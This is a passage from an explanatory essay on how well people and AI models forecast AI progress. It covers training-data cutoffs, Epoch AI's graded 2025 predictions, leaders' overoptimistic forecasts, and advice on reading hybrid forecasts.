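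Language models may also rely on outdated information about AI because their training data ends at a fixed date. GPT-5.4's training data ends in August 2025, when the best FrontierMath score was at most 40%. By September 2026, the best score had reached 94%. Search tools let a model look up the current score, but it may still reason from old examples of what AI can do. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a test in which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Giving the models recent articles reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

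The age of the training data is only part of the explanation. In Wu and colleagues' test, Llama 3.3 had the second-oldest training data but the smallest median error on dates, while GPT-4o, whose data was only two months older, had the largest. Dates of AI advances were also easier for the models to predict than those in biology, chemistry, physics or medicine.

### The case that AI is an ordinary subject

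Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field in which techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail, but reports that some experts see no problem. Good evidence supports those experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people on their predictions, made about a year ahead, of the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome |
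|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

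This crowd's forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, while the LEAP panel's later forecast was far too low. Most of the crowd's members had come through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The choice of forecasters may therefore matter more than the formula that combines their forecasts. But members who expected slower progress did about as well on the year's questions, so their views about the long run don't explain the difference.

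The crowd's forecasts were too low for revenue and cybersecurity, and too high for software repairs and public concern. Prieto found a similar mixture in an earlier Metaculus tournament, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and research output. A hybrid that raised every forecast about AI to correct for past underestimates would make some of them worse.

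The recent misses also reflect fewer independent events than their number suggests, so a correction fitted to them would rest on only a few events. If ten unrelated forecasts each had an even chance of being too low, all ten would be too low about once in 1,000 cases. If the ten depended on only two unrelated events, it would happen one time in four. By Todd's own account, many of his misses came from a single uncertainty, whether the faster progress after 2024 would continue. The measurements overlap too. Costa found that 52 of 71 quantitative results in an audit of AI progress came from one METR programme, and calculated that the whole set was equivalent to fewer than two sources of equal size.

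Earlier forecasts looked better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 352 AI researchers' 2016 predictions about 32 milestones and judged them "just right" overall. The review came out in 2023, before the jump in mathematics, so it can't show whether forecasters have since begun to underestimate progress. But it is evidence against the idea that experts always underestimate AI.

Company leaders' forecasts are especially interesting for a hybrid because their errors went the other way, and pooling works best when one source predicts too early and another too late. At the start of 2025, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI's solution came about 20 months later, close to the date he suggested. Mayland said this remark influenced his forecast most, and his 40% for 2030 was twice the panel's median.

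Leaders also have a commercial reason to sound optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which collects prominent predictions about AI, found that only one of the five that had come due was correct. The failures included predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The list is short and favours bold claims, and it counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a failure. These results are still a good reason to push back the dates leaders predict before pooling them.

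### How to read a hybrid forecast about AI

The exact wording of a question matters, because a forecast about what the Clay Institute will certify by 2027 and one about what AI can prove by then may be 90 percentage points apart. If a hybrid's forecast for a benchmark or another technical measure is well below what recent growth would produce, it is more likely to be too low than too high. The reader can adjust it part of the way towards the trend, but the trend may not continue, since a benchmark can change version or reach its maximum.

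Forecasters have sometimes expected too much change in public opinion and the wider economy, so the record gives no good reason to adjust those forecasts upwards. Revenue is an exception, because forecasts of it have repeatedly been too low.

Agreement between people and bots is a weaker reason to trust a forecast about AI than one about most other subjects. Both may have started from the same history and given the same weight to the status quo, so five forecasts of 5% may be no more informative than one. It helps to know whether the model made its forecast before seeing the human figure, when its training data ended, and whether it searched for the latest results. A separate forecast from someone who expects much faster progress is worth reading for its reasoning, even if it gets little weight in the combined forecast.

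Forecasts that depend on a decision, such as how a new law would affect AI development, call for the most caution. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "if this, then that" questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The researchers thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters on such questions. Until someone publishes scores on resolved AI questions, a hybrid's forecast for 2030 or 2040 is best read as a summary of current informed opinion. The date it was made matters, since LEAP's superforecasters revised their view considerably within nine months.
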